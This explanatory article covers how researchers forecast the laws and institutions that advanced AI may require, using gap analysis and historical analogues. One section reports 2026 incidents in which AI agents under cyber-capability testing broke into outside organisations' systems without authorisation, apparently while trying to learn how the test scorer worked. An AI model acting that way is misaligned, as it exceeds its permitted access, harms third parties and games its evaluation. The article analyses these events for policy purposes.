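# Forecasting the policy needs that advanced AI may create

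## What a forecast of policy needs is, and why people make one

A forecast of policy needs is an attempt to work out in advance which rules, powers and public bodies a society will lack once a technology has changed. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) governance make such forecasts because parliaments and agencies usually need years to turn an idea into a law that works, while AI developers release more capable systems every few months. A government that waits until a problem is clear before starting on a remedy will have to live with the problem until the remedy is ready. Starting earlier means guessing what the problem will be, and the guess may be wrong.

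A policy need is a rule, power, institution or capacity without which a serious harm would go unaddressed or a large benefit unrealised. "Serious" and "large" are value judgements, so forecasters who agree on every fact may still disagree about whether a need exists. Both concerns came up in September 2026, when Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, gathered senior officials to prepare the European Union's priorities for 2027 and AI dominated the agenda. *As AI accelerates, governments are increasingly being left behind* (Satariano and Kang, 2026) reports that the Union's new AI czar set out ways to gain economically from the technology, while others raised its risks.

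Policy demand, by contrast, is pressure from voters, officials, firms or events for government to act, whether or not a need exists. A need can exist for years with little demand. *The New Anticipatory Governance Culture for Innovation* (Ahern, 2025) describes how the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency trading platform, in late 2022 convinced many regulators that they could no longer leave the crypto sector outside their rules. Customers' money had been no safer the year before, so for anyone who counts such losses as serious, the need already existed. In many countries, demand for regulation came only with the losses.

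People may also demand intervention when there is nothing for it to prevent. In 2008, opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, asked the European Court of Human Rights to stop its start-up, alleging that it might set off a runaway reaction and destroy the Earth. The court refused an interim order. As far as physicists could tell, there was no such danger, because cosmic rays had been striking the planet at higher energies for billions of years without destroying it. The accelerator has since run for years.

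A forecaster has to distinguish policy needs from demand for policy because they have different causes. A need depends on what the technology does and what the law already covers, while demand depends a good deal on elections, headlines and lobbying. A forecaster may therefore foresee a need correctly but be wrong to expect a law.

### The chain from capability to remedy

A forecaster has to answer six questions in sequence to get from a claim about AI to a claim about policy. Telephone fraud with copied voices will illustrate them.

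1. What will AI systems be able to do? Suppose that a system can hold a live telephone conversation in a voice copied from a short recording.
2. How will people use it? Suppose that fraudsters ring parents in the voices of their children and ask for money.
3. What effects follow? Victims lose savings, and perhaps people in general stop trusting the telephone.
4. What do existing law and institutions already handle? Fraud is a crime whatever the tool, and some countries oblige banks to refund certain victims.
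5. What is left over? There may be a regulatory gap, meaning a situation that the law misses, covers unclearly or covers in a way that defeats its own purpose. Or the law may be adequate and the police too few to trace calls across borders, which is an institutional gap.
6. How long does the remedy take to build? A new criminal offence needs a statute. A system for verifying callers needs a statute, a technical standard and new equipment at every telephone company.

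*Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, sorts the field's open questions in a similar way. Its technical parameters cover what future systems can do and when, its deployment parameters cover who will build and use them, and its governance parameters cover when and why intervention is likely to work. The review notes that researchers had produced more organised work on the nature of the problem than on concrete proposals. If that is still true, the early links in the chain are better developed than the late ones.

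One wrong answer is enough to spoil the forecast. A forecaster who overestimates how well AI can copy voices gives parliament a law about a machine that nobody has. If the copied voices turn up mainly in customer service and the forecaster expected another use, new powers go to the wrong agency. A forecaster who overlooks existing fraud law proposes a duplicate offence, and one who misjudges the building time proposes the right remedy too late to prevent the damage. If each of the six answers independently has an 80% chance of being right, all six are right about 26% of the time. At 90% each, the figure is 53%. These figures are only illustrative, because real answers are not independent and can be partly right. They still show why being confident about AI capabilities does not justify being equally confident about policy.

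The last link also affects the first, because the time a remedy takes to build determines how far ahead AI must be forecast. A remedy that takes five years to build requires a forecast of AI five years ahead. The slowest remedies, which often involve new institutions, therefore depend on the longest and least reliable forecasts.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that to avoid a technology's unwanted effects, people must know that it has or will have harmful effects, and they must be able to change it. These two conditions rarely hold at the same time. Early on, people can still change the technology but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are apparent, Collingridge wrote, "control has become costly and slow".

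More study would not fully remove this early ignorance. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, explains that a young technology is still changing, and that its effects become evident only when people have deployed it, scaled it up and made it part of social and economic life. Being part of social and economic life also makes the technology harder to control. Ahern gives the business model of the large online platforms as an example.

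Collingridge did not expect better prediction to resolve his dilemma, because he thought nobody could foresee a technology's development in any detail. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that the many writers who cite the dilemma seldom engage with his proposals for dealing with it. His main advice was to favour technologies and decisions that people can correct. He recommended keeping several technical options open, choosing designs that still perform tolerably when someone has made a mistake, and watching for entrenchment. A system of many small units is easier to change than one with a few very large units that depend on specialised and costly infrastructure. He also thought that knowledge about a class of similar decisions might help people avoid big mistakes, even before anyone had experience of operating the technology.

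A forecast of policy needs addresses the first half of the dilemma by providing a little knowledge earlier, and correctability addresses the second by making late changes easier. A government can pursue both. The dilemma is also a matter of degree. Knowledge and the difficulty of control both grow gradually, and for many technologies there is probably a period in which a government has some knowledge and can still act on it. (AI policy has a similar problem, the evidence dilemma, in which officials must choose between acting on thin evidence and waiting until it is too late to act.) A forecast is worth making if it lengthens that period enough to matter, and how much is enough depends on how fast the law can change.

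### The pacing problem

Collingridge's dilemma would exist even if law changed as fast as technology. In practice, law tends to change more slowly, which is known as the pacing problem. In the introduction to *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), a book about this problem, Andrew Askland describes privacy rules that address information technology as it was at one moment, while the technology moves away from the concepts lawmakers used to draft them. He argues that the damage goes beyond outdated wording, because a court or regulator that misunderstands the facts cannot apply even a sound principle well.

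Part of the problem is that some laws are written as if conditions will not change. In 1990 the US Congress amended the Clean Air Act to impose increasingly onerous duties on states with too much ozone. It tied those duties to the ozone standard at the time, 0.12 parts per million averaged over one hour, even though the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that standard every five years. In 1997 the agency changed both the stringency and the form of the standard. The scheme of duties no longer made sense, and extensive litigation followed. Congress had unintentionally forecast that the standard would stay the same. Perhaps the best reply to people who would rather not forecast at all is that legislators who don't consider the future usually end up assuming it will resemble the present.

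The other part lies in the institutions. Legislatures take up only a small share of the issues before them, agencies must produce more and more analysis for their rules to survive in court, and judges follow precedent. In 2001 a US appeals court judged six-year-old conduct by Microsoft and remarked that "six years seems like an eternity in the computer industry". Food law changed even more slowly. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in animals. Research soon suggested that at least half of all chemicals might do so at very high doses, but Congress did not update the rule until 1996. Scholars dispute how far American rulemaking has slowed overall, so these cases are better evidence that long lags happen than that lags are getting longer.

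Some people defend the law's slowness. Warren Burger, later Chief Justice of the United States, wrote in 1967 that it was not the law's role to keep fully in pace with science. People plan around stable rules, and a rule that comes too early can lock in an inferior technology. American judges and juries once had to decide whether silicone breast implants were safe before scientists had gathered adequate data. A lag is a defect only where it leaves a need unmet, and some lags delay only things that people demand but do not need.

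### How far AI can move while a law is in preparation

A policy's lead time runs from the decision to prepare it to the day it works in practice. To compare lead times with the pace of AI progress, a forecaster needs a measure of that pace. The most common is the time horizon, which the research organisation METR publishes. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs AI systems on the same tasks and finds the task length at which a system's success rate falls to one half. A system with a four-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours, however long the system itself takes.

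METR (January 2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, estimated a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The horizon doubled about every 7 months since 2019, and about every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute (May 2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, later found a longer doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's stricter 80% horizon.

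A law could plausibly need 36 months from decision to application, since the EU AI Act took more than three years just to get from proposal to entry into force.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 36 months | Growth in time horizon | A 16-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | about 5 | about 35-fold | about 14 working weeks |
| 4 months | 9 | 512-fold | about 4 working years |

In both rows, drafting starts when AI systems can do two days' work with a 50% success rate. Because the doubling times differ by three months, the law ends up applying to systems capable of a season's work in one row and a whole research project in the other. The drafters cannot know which doubling time will hold, and neither trend has to continue.

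METR's time-horizon measurements are least reliable for the most capable AI systems, the ones from which a lawmaker would most like to extrapolate. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its current tasks are too short to test the strongest systems properly. It therefore gave only a lower bound, "at least 16 hours", for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic.

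The time horizon also does not measure social effect, so a 512-fold rise in task length does not imply a 512-fold rise in fraud, unemployment or scientific discovery. METR's tasks come largely from software work, and a program can score most of them. Much of what people do in offices, hospitals and courts is harder to specify and to check. A programmer who can test the result may find a system useful even if it fails half the time, but a pharmacist may not. Price, legal liability and habit also affect how widely people use a system. The time horizon therefore covers part of the first question in the chain and none of the other five.

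### Anticipatory governance

Some scholars conclude that prediction is the wrong aim. Peter French, in his foreword to the volume by Marchant and colleagues, called it "virtually impossible" to predict the significant outcomes of emerging technologies across populations. Anticipatory governance is an attempt to prepare without predicting, with an emphasis on being able to respond. Guston (2010), in *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*, defines it as a capacity, extended throughout society, to manage emerging technologies "while such management is still possible". He traces "anticipation" to Latin roots meaning to take into possession beforehand, and insists that it does not mean the same as "predict".

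Guston divides the capacity into four parts. Foresight produces several plausible futures for people to debate. Engagement brings researchers and the public into a two-way exchange, and integration puts social scientists to work alongside natural scientists and engineers. The fourth, which he calls "ensemble-ization", means doing the other three together, because each supplies material for the others. At his centre at Arizona State University, which studied nanotechnology, researchers ran a scenario workshop with a laboratory that was developing a table-top device to diagnose disease before symptoms appear. The laboratory's scientists changed the focus of their research afterwards. The example comes from the centre's own account and concerns a research programme rather than a law, but it shows foresight altering a decision while it was still easy to change.

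His later article, *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014), answers three objections: that nanotechnology was too indistinct to govern, that the public knew almost nothing about it, and that working closely with scientists made practitioners complicit in scientific hubris. The second objection is much weaker for AI, because many people now use it. The third still applies, because outsiders who want to study the most advanced systems often depend on the companies that build them.

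The term has since become more associated with government. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, uses it to mean applying foresight systematically throughout policy analysis, engagement and decision-making. *Anticipatory governance for newcomers*, a study of the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Finland and Korea, adds a consensus on a desirable future, which makes the value judgement explicit. Ahern, writing about regulators, adds experiments and learning from them. She also points out that a government may first respond to foresight by moving staff and money to an issue, rather than by making new rules straight away.

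Anticipation resembles forecasting because a ministry with a limited budget cannot prepare equally for every plausible future. When it trains inspectors for one future and not another, it has judged the first more likely or more dangerous, even if it has not written down a probability.

### Who makes such forecasts

The best-known forerunner was the US Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress created in 1972 to advise it on the likely consequences of new technologies and closed in 1995. In 1986 the Office warned that technology was changing faster than intellectual property law, a quarter of a century before there was a book on the pacing problem.

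Government foresight units now do some of this work. Ahern names Australia, Canada, Estonia, Finland and Singapore as pioneers, and suspects that many other governments that say they have adopted foresight have little to show yet. Governments share methods through the OECD's Government Foresight Community and a network run by the European Commission. *Mysterious faces of hybridisation* reports that the European Union has made strategic foresight part of its regular agenda, and the UN Secretary-General has made it one of five key areas.

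Outside government, the work is divided roughly along the chain. Organisations such as METR measure capabilities. Forecasting groups such as Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute collect probabilities from experts and practised forecasters. Law scholars and think tanks look for gaps in existing law, and university centres such as Guston's study effects and public values. The American nanotechnology programme spent roughly $25 million over ten years on two such centres, according to *The Pumpkin or the Tiger?*. *Advanced AI Governance* estimated that it covered at most 70% of the research on many questions, partly because a significant share of the important work on AI was unpublished, so outsiders cannot check it.

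## Finding where existing law and institutions will fall short

The search for missing rules is usually called gap analysis. It covers the fourth and fifth questions in the chain from capability to remedy: what existing law and institutions already handle, and what remains. An analyst describes the new conduct precisely, lists the existing rules and public bodies relevant to it, tests each one, and classifies any that fail.

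Home-made guns are a simple example. A private person can now download a file and print a working firearm at home. *Structuring Techlaw* (Crootof and Ard, 2021) explains that the US Gun Control Act of 1968 requires manufacturers to hold a licence and make their weapons traceable, but defines manufacturers as people who make guns to sell or distribute. These requirements therefore don't apply to someone who prints a gun for personal use. This gap mattered little for decades, because making a gun took skill and money and it was easier to buy one.

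The description comes first because the rest of the analysis depends on it. An analyst who wrote "3D printing" instead of describing the conduct would look for rules about printers, most of which never make a gun. Conduct is the right unit because, as Bennett Moses (2007) explains in *Recurring Dilemmas*, a new technology creates legal problems when it lets people do things, make things or form relationships that were impossible before. The electric can opener only saved time, so it required no change in the law. Crootof and Ard also include conduct that was always possible but used to be rare, such as making guns at home.

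The list of existing rules has to include general ones. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes made fun of a Vermont justice of the peace who thought he could not decide a case about a butter churn because there was no law about churns. For AI, the list should start with contract, negligence and fraud, before any statutes specifically about AI.

Forecasters can test an existing rule by asking whether it applies, whether applying it serves its purpose, and whether a public body has the authority, information, staff and money to apply it. There is a regulatory gap if the rule does not apply, applies unclearly or defeats its own purpose. There is an institutional gap if the rule is sound but no public body can apply it. A legislature can sometimes close a regulatory gap by passing a single clause, but closing an institutional gap may require recruiting and training investigators, which takes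 longer.

### Four ways in which a law can fail

Bennett Moses sorts the legal problems that follow technological change into four types. The simplest is a new harm or benefit that needs its own law. Railways injured workers, disrupted towns and concentrated economic power, so governments passed laws specifically about railways. Laws can also spread a new benefit, for example by requiring health insurers to pay for in vitro fertilisation.

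Uncertainty arises when lawyers cannot agree how an existing rule applies. When a divorcing couple in Tennessee fought over their frozen embryos, the trial judge treated the embryos as children and gave custody to the wife. An appeal court gave the couple joint control, and the state's supreme court then held that embryos were neither persons nor property. Better drafting could hardly have prevented the dispute. Someone who bans vehicles from a park can specify whether bicycles count, but nobody drafting a custody law in 1900 could have specified whether "mother" meant the woman who supplied the egg or the woman who gave birth, because they had always been the same woman.

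A rule may also apply clearly but cover too much or too little for its purpose. The Americans with Disabilities Act protects people whose impairment "limits" a major life activity. The Supreme Court read the present tense strictly, so the Act probably did not stop employers from rejecting a healthy applicant because of a gene for a disease that might develop later. Congress addressed genetic discrimination in a separate statute in 2008.

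Finally, a rule can outlive the facts that justified it. Some American states once let farmers claim compensation for damage by stray cattle only if they had put up a proper fence. As long as fencing was expensive, these statutes kept the range open for cattle drovers. Once barbed wire made it cheap to fence large tracts, they no longer had that effect. Bennett Moses also counts a rule as obsolete when people have stopped doing what it regulates, or when enforcing it has become too expensive, as with bans on performance-enhancing drugs that no test can detect.

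A forecaster who looks only for missing laws will overlook many of these problems, because they come from laws that already exist. For example, American rules make commercial lorries stop for ten hours a day so that the driver can rest. For driverless lorries, the policy need may be to remove this rule.

### Who should decide

All four types describe rules, but Crootof and Ard also ask who should settle the questions a technology raises. They distinguish uncertainty about whether and how existing law applies (application uncertainty), whether applying it achieves the law's purpose (normative uncertainty), and which body has the authority, competence and legitimacy to decide (institutional uncertainty).

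It is a matter of interpretation whether a speed limit written for human drivers applies to a self-driving car. Whether it should apply depends on its purpose. A limit that exists because people react slowly may be pointless for a machine, but one that exists to save fuel still makes sense. A court could extend the limit to the car but has no general power to make law. A legislature has that power but less expertise. The road safety agency knows a great deal about cars but not necessarily about robotics.

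An analyst who stops once the meaning of a rule is clear can miss a serious problem. A group of experts on the law of war considered whether civilian data counts as a civilian object, and concluded that it does not because data is neither visible nor tangible. On their reading, the law forbids an army to destroy a bank branch but lets it destroy the bank's digital records. Their answer settled how the rule applies to data but left civilians unprotected against such attacks.

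Crootof and Ard also separate gaps, where perhaps no law applies, from overlaps, where several laws do and may conflict. For example, American regulators have classified cryptocurrency as a currency, a security and a commodity, each with its own duties. The same facts can support either description. If one set of rules covers houses and another covers boats, a houseboat could fall under both or be a new kind of thing that neither covers. People who want new legislation have a reason to call this a gap, while people who would rather clarify existing law have a reason to call it an overlap. A forecaster should therefore check any claim of a gap made by someone promoting new legislation.

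Institutional gaps include more than uncertainty about which agency is in charge. Even if everyone agrees that an agency is responsible, it may have only three inspectors and no laboratory. An analyst who doesn't check budgets and staffing will mistake a law that exists on paper for one that is enforced.

### Later disruptions and changing values

Liu, Maas and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption* (2020), object to analysing AI one application at a time. Their example is deepfakes, realistic false images and video made with AI. In 2019 Virginia banned deepfakes in non-consensual pornography, and California and China followed with their own bans. Liu and colleagues warned that attention to fake video might lead people to underestimate fake text, two years before ChatGPT let almost anyone generate convincing text.

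Their model also implies that one technology can disrupt the law several times. This can happen when an invention lets people do what they already wanted to do, when someone notices a use that nobody had thought of, and when people start to exploit a use they had known about but resisted. The later disruptions can be sudden, and they don't require new technology. An analysis of an AI model's legal effects written on the day of its release may therefore be out of date within a year, even if the model never changes.

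In Liu and colleagues' terms, the law may adapt (development), give way to other means of control (displacement), or partly break down (destruction). Drones could lead to all three: new rules on liability and no-fly zones, more police surveillance from the air, and drug smuggling that bypasses the usual controls.

*The technology triad* (Hopster and Maas, 2023) considers what happens when values change as well. It calls a problem first-order if existing norms can resolve it, and second-order if it puts those norms in doubt. The contraceptive pill separated sex from pregnancy and helped change sexual morals well beyond what its promoters had expected. A forecaster in 1955 who judged the pill's likely effects by the morals of the time would probably have listed policy needs that few people accepted twenty years later.

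They propose looking for such changes by comparing how ethicists and lawyers separately analyse a technology, then tracing how changes in law might alter values and vice versa. For example, automated legal decisions might lead people to care more about speed and less about transparency. Fewer people would then see the lack of a right to an explanation as a gap. The method is harder to apply than Bennett Moses's list because nobody knows what people will value in 2040, but forecasters who use it have to state whose values define the need.

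An analyst who applied each classification to telephone fraud with copied voices would notice different things.

| Classification | What an analyst might notice |
|---|---|
| Bennett Moses | A refund rule that covers only unauthorised payments does not help a parent who authorised the transfer under a false belief. |
| Crootof and Ard | Banking, telephone and consumer regulators each have some claim to the problem, and none clearly leads. |
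| Liu and colleagues | Telephone companies may come to rely on technical checks on callers, with fraud law playing a smaller part. |
| Hopster and Maas | People may stop treating a familiar voice as a reason for trust, which changes what they want the law to protect. |

Bennett Moses's list is probably the most useful for a first pass, because an analyst can apply it to one statute at a time. Crootof and Ard's work is better for catching a mistaken diagnosis. The other two matter most for forecasts many years ahead.

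### Why many gaps close and some stay open

Existing law turns out to cover most supposed gaps. Bennett Moses points out in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* that killing someone with a newly designed device is murder, just as it is with bare hands. Crootof and Ard believe that most existing law can apply to most new technologies most of the time. This is their judgement as specialists who have studied many cases, and nobody has measured how often it holds.

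Courts close many gaps without new legislation. American judges used to admit a business record without testimony from its author only if it was the original or the first permanent copy. Computers constantly overwrite their records, and printouts used in court are usually made for the trial. On a strict reading, a computerised business therefore had no admissible records, so many courts changed the rule. Much judge-made law also consists of broad standards, such as reasonable care, which judges can apply to new facts. Some lawyers conclude that these general tools are nearly always enough, and that special statutes for each new technology mostly protect established firms.

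But judges can extend old law badly. The Supreme Court of Illinois held that a railway line was a kind of public thoroughfare, which helped the company argue that it had no duty to fence out its neighbours' animals. A later decision held that the line was not a public thoroughfare, and the railway won again.

Some gaps persist because a statute's wording leaves courts little room for interpretation. In 1992 the US Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to compensate copyright owners for digital copying, but the Act excluded recordings on a computer's hard drive. MP3 players copied music from hard drives, so the Act became ineffective in less than six years. Judges are especially reluctant to extend a criminal statute beyond its wording, because people should be able to know in advance what is a crime.

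Other gaps persist because somebody profits from them. Several American privacy statutes restrict what librarians or financial institutions may do with personal information. Data aggregators can gather much the same information from people's browsing without being covered by those statutes, and they have good reason to oppose an amendment. Courts also decide only the disputes that someone brings, so a practice that costs each of ten million people a few dollars may never reach a judge.

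Writing laws that name no technology can only partly prevent legal gaps. Bennett Moses illustrates this with a rule that every car must have anti-lock brakes. A neutral version would set a maximum stopping distance and let manufacturers choose their brakes, but it would be unfair to a future car that stopped slowly and bounced harmlessly off whatever it hit. A drafter could keep making the wording more general until the rule required everyone to act so as to preserve human life. That rule would treat all technologies alike but give a car manufacturer almost no guidance.

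As a rough guide, these cases suggest that a gap will probably close without legislation if the relevant rule is a broad standard and an identifiable victim can afford to sue. The gap is more likely to last if the rule depends on a closed definition or a particular state of mind, or if the victims do not know they have been harmed.

### The agent incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little human supervision) entered the computers of several outside organisations without authorisation. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) concluded that the company's agents had probably carried out an attack on 11–13 July on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) reported that about 700 agents joined the attack during a test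 of their cyber capabilities, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026), Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Agents also entered the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

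A gap analysis could examine a case in which a company starts AI agents for a lawful purpose and the agents enter a stranger's computer system without permission. In this case, no employee chose the target or approved the entry. If one had, it would be ordinary hacking and most of the difficulty would disappear.

**Intent.** The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes a person who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and thereby obtains information. Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires that the person intended to secure access and knew it was unauthorised. The agents' entry was plainly unauthorised, but it is hard to find a person with the required state of mind. The engineers intended to run a test. The agents may have behaved as if they had a goal, but they are not legal persons, so nobody can prosecute them.

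In Bennett Moses's terms, the offence is under-inclusive if its purpose is to protect computers from intrusion, but it works as it should if its purpose is to punish wicked choices. Criminal law does not usually punish pure accidents, and many people would not want it to. The case for a new offence is stronger where a developer knew that its agents might break out and ran them anyway. Knowing of a risk is not the same as intending the result, so a reckless developer might commit no hacking offence. Whether this gap is a policy need depends on whether civil liability and regulators can deter such recklessness.

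Existing law already fills much of the supposed gap in liability for harm caused by AI. A company cannot escape a negligence claim by pleading that its software did the damage. Hugging Face, for example, could argue that OpenAI had failed to take reasonable care in containing its test. The word "agent" can mislead here, because in the law of agency an agent is a person who acts on behalf of another, and American lawyers generally treat a computer program as an instrument.

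A negligence claim over an AI agent's break-in would face obstacles. Practices for containing AI agents are largely unsettled, so a court would have little basis for judging what was reasonable. Many common-law courts also restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, which may include the cost of investigating a break-in and rebuilding systems. The European Union's updated product liability rules cover software, including AI, but they compensate only natural persons, so a company whose systems an agent had entered could not use them. Victims would also need the developer's logs to prove what happened. These are problems of uncertainty and proof, and a few court decisions or a rule on access to logs might resolve most of them.

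The law usually requires the victim of a break-in to report it. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation that controls personal data must normally notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a breach. American securities rules give a listed company four business days to disclose a cyber incident after deciding that it is material. These laws are designed for intruders who hide. In the 2026 break-ins, the intruders were AI agents belonging to well-known companies, which could find out more about what had happened than the victims could. On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed the attack on it, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible.

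Some AI laws do place duties on the developer, but they fit these events poorly. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, generally gives large developers 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to a state emergency office. The definition centres on death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. It is unclear whether a break-in that injured nobody would qualify. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models (models that can perform many tasks) to report serious incidents without undue delay. But it excludes most research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it is debatable whether the Act would apply to an unreleased model.

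None of these duties clearly requires the developer to warn the organisation that the developer's agents have entered its systems. This is the most obvious regulatory gap in the case. Prompt warning lets victims limit the damage, and they cannot sue over an intrusion they do not know about. It would also be fairly simple to draft a rule requiring whoever runs an agent to notify the affected organisation within a fixed time of discovering the intrusion.

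**Jurisdiction.** Several states can usually claim jurisdiction over a cross-border intrusion, so their laws overlap. Australia's computer offences apply when the result of the conduct occurs wholly or partly in Australia, even if the person responsible is abroad. An Australian prosecutor would therefore have grounds to act over the Medicare portal, but would face the same problem of intent as an American one and might have to obtain the evidence from a company overseas. The developer's home government would not normally be responsible under international law for a private company's test unless it had directed or controlled the conduct.

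Gaps in institutions are easier to miss than gaps in law. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates aircraft accidents in the United States, and it has the staff and legal power to establish their cause. In July 2026 no American public body had a comparable standing duty for AI accidents. The published account of the agents' behaviour came from OpenAI and from private research organisations such as METR. Their work was valuable, but this arrangement depends on a developer's willingness to open its records. A notification law would do little good if the office receiving the notices could not investigate them, and building that capacity would probably take longer than passing the law.

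### Had anyone named these gaps beforehand?

Gregory Mandel, a law professor, claims in *Legal Evolution in Response to Technological Change* (2017) that the types of legal dispute a new technology will cause are often unforeseeable. If he is right, looking for gaps in existing law and institutions can achieve little before the disputes arise.

The 2026 incidents count against a strong version of his claim. Hopster and Maas had asked in 2023 whether criminal law's requirement of a guilty mind could fit crimes that AI systems carry out, using the example of trading agents that discover fraudulent strategies. Ayres and Balkin (2024) made this problem central to *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions*. They argued that where liability depends on intention, using AI might shield people from it, and that the law should judge AI agents by objective standards such as reasonable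 care. Questions of responsibility also depend on the line between an agent and an object, which Liu and colleagues had noted in 2020 that some AI systems blur.

Researchers had also foreseen the difficulty of tracing an agent to its owner. Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, assessed agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. A companion paper, *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), noted that an investigator may not know whom to investigate after an incident. The four days between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's finding are a mild example of this.

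These proposals dealt mainly with deployed agents. A company has a reason to give an identifier to an agent it sends out to book flights, but it may see no reason to label one it believes it has sealed inside a test. A law requiring identifiers only for deployed agents would have been sensible, but had it been in force in July 2026, it would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

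Other cases fit Mandel's claim better. When the US Congress banned trade in tools for breaking copy protection in 1998, it had in mind devices that pirates would build and sell. Hackers published computer code instead, and the first case under the statute was partly about whether distributing code was protected speech. According to Crootof and Ard, nobody in Congress had imagined that the First Amendment might protect the use of such a tool. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had a similar gap, as it contained no rules for general-purpose models.

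Researchers may have done better with AI agents because the problem of intent follows from the wording of the law. If an offence requires a guilty mind and software can commit the act without anyone having one, a careful reader can find the gap before any incident, without predicting who will attack whom. The dispute over computer code depended on what hackers would decide to do, which no one could learn from the statute. Gap analysis should therefore be more reliable for failures that follow from a rule's terms than for those that depend on how people will behave.

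The successes also look more impressive in hindsight than they should, because legal scholars have named many possible gaps in AI law and it is easy to pick out the few that matched events. A fair test would collect every gap that researchers named in, say, 2024, and count how many had led to real disputes by a fixed date. The works on AI agents gave no probabilities or dates for the disputes they described, so a legislator reading them in 2024 could have learned what might go wrong, but not how soon or which problem to deal with first.

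## Drawing lessons from earlier technologies

Gap analysis reveals little about how companies, governments and criminals will behave once they have a new technology. Forecasters often try to estimate this by drawing lessons for AI from an analogue, which can be an earlier technology or its regulation.

The history of aviation can help forecasters judge whether AI accidents will create a need for public investigators. Such investigators became necessary in aviation because crashes have complicated causes, the airline and the manufacturer hold much of the evidence and may be liable for what it shows, and an unexplained fault can kill again when the same design flies all over the world. AI seems to share these features, because an agent's behaviour is hard to explain afterwards, its developer holds the logs, and one model may run in thousands of products. AI accidents will therefore probably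 create the same need.

Aviation's system of accident investigation would need small changes to work for AI. An airliner crash is obvious, but an AI agent's intrusion may go unnoticed for weeks, so investigators would depend on a duty to report. Wreckage also lasts longer than computer logs, which a company may delete in the ordinary course of business. If a legislature copied aviation law without adding rules on reporting and keeping logs, investigators might not learn of incidents or have the evidence to study them.

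Drawing lessons from an earlier technology mainly involves finding which of its features created the need for a policy. Aircraft and AI systems are both complicated machines, but that similarity alone doesn't show that AI needs an accident investigation board, since church organs are also complicated and don't have one.

People compare AI to earlier technologies to predict policy needs, to justify borrowing institutions, and to persuade audiences. To predict a need, the earlier technology must share the causes of that need with AI, whether or not the government of the time responded well. To justify borrowing an institution, a forecaster must also show that the institution worked and that AI meets the conditions under which it worked. A comparison meant to persuade only has to be familiar and vivid, which is partly why campaigners compare AI to nuclear weapons.

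Waller (2001), in *Classifying and Analyzing Analogies*, separates figurative comparisons from arguments by analogy, and objects that the saying "analogies never prove anything" treats all analogies as figures of speech. He divides the arguments into deductive ones, such as a lawyer's claim that a court must treat a new case like an old one, and inductive ones. Forecasting AI's policy needs from those of earlier technologies is inductive, because shared features make a shared need more probable without proving it.

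### Four technologies and the conditions for copying them

In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested an international body for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material. Others wanted the openness of the early internet, or a pause in research like the one geneticists observed in the 1970s. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the American research organisation RAND, examined nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose these four mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy how each had been governed.

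Nuclear weapons spread more slowly than people expected. President Kennedy feared that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only ten have ever had them, and one of those, South Africa, dismantled its own. Vermeer notes that the effort to stop their spread focused on things inspectors can find, such as fissile material, test explosions and missiles. Secrecy was less dependable, because a leak can't be undone and a determined state can repeat the research.

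Encryption is mostly mathematics and software. When academics invented a practical form of strong encryption in the 1970s, the US National Security Agency feared it would no longer be able to read foreign communications. After a public dispute, the agency reached an understanding with academics about reviewing sensitive research. That understanding later collapsed as the government treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, even as banks and online shops came to depend on it. By about 2000 the government had dropped most of the controls. They had probably slowed the spread of strong encryption, but motivated users got it anyway and American firms lost sales. The controls also left weak "export-grade" encryption in technical standards. As late as 2023, researchers found flaws linked to this practice in a radio standard that emergency services use.

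The US government paid for the early research on the internet, became an important first customer, and in 1995 handed the main network over to private companies. Vermeer thinks this may be the best case for governance led by the private sector. The approach had a drawback for the government, since the engineers who set internet standards once refused an American request to make lawful interception easier.

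Vermeer compares the technologies on a few characteristics that affect how people can govern them.

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety or security risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
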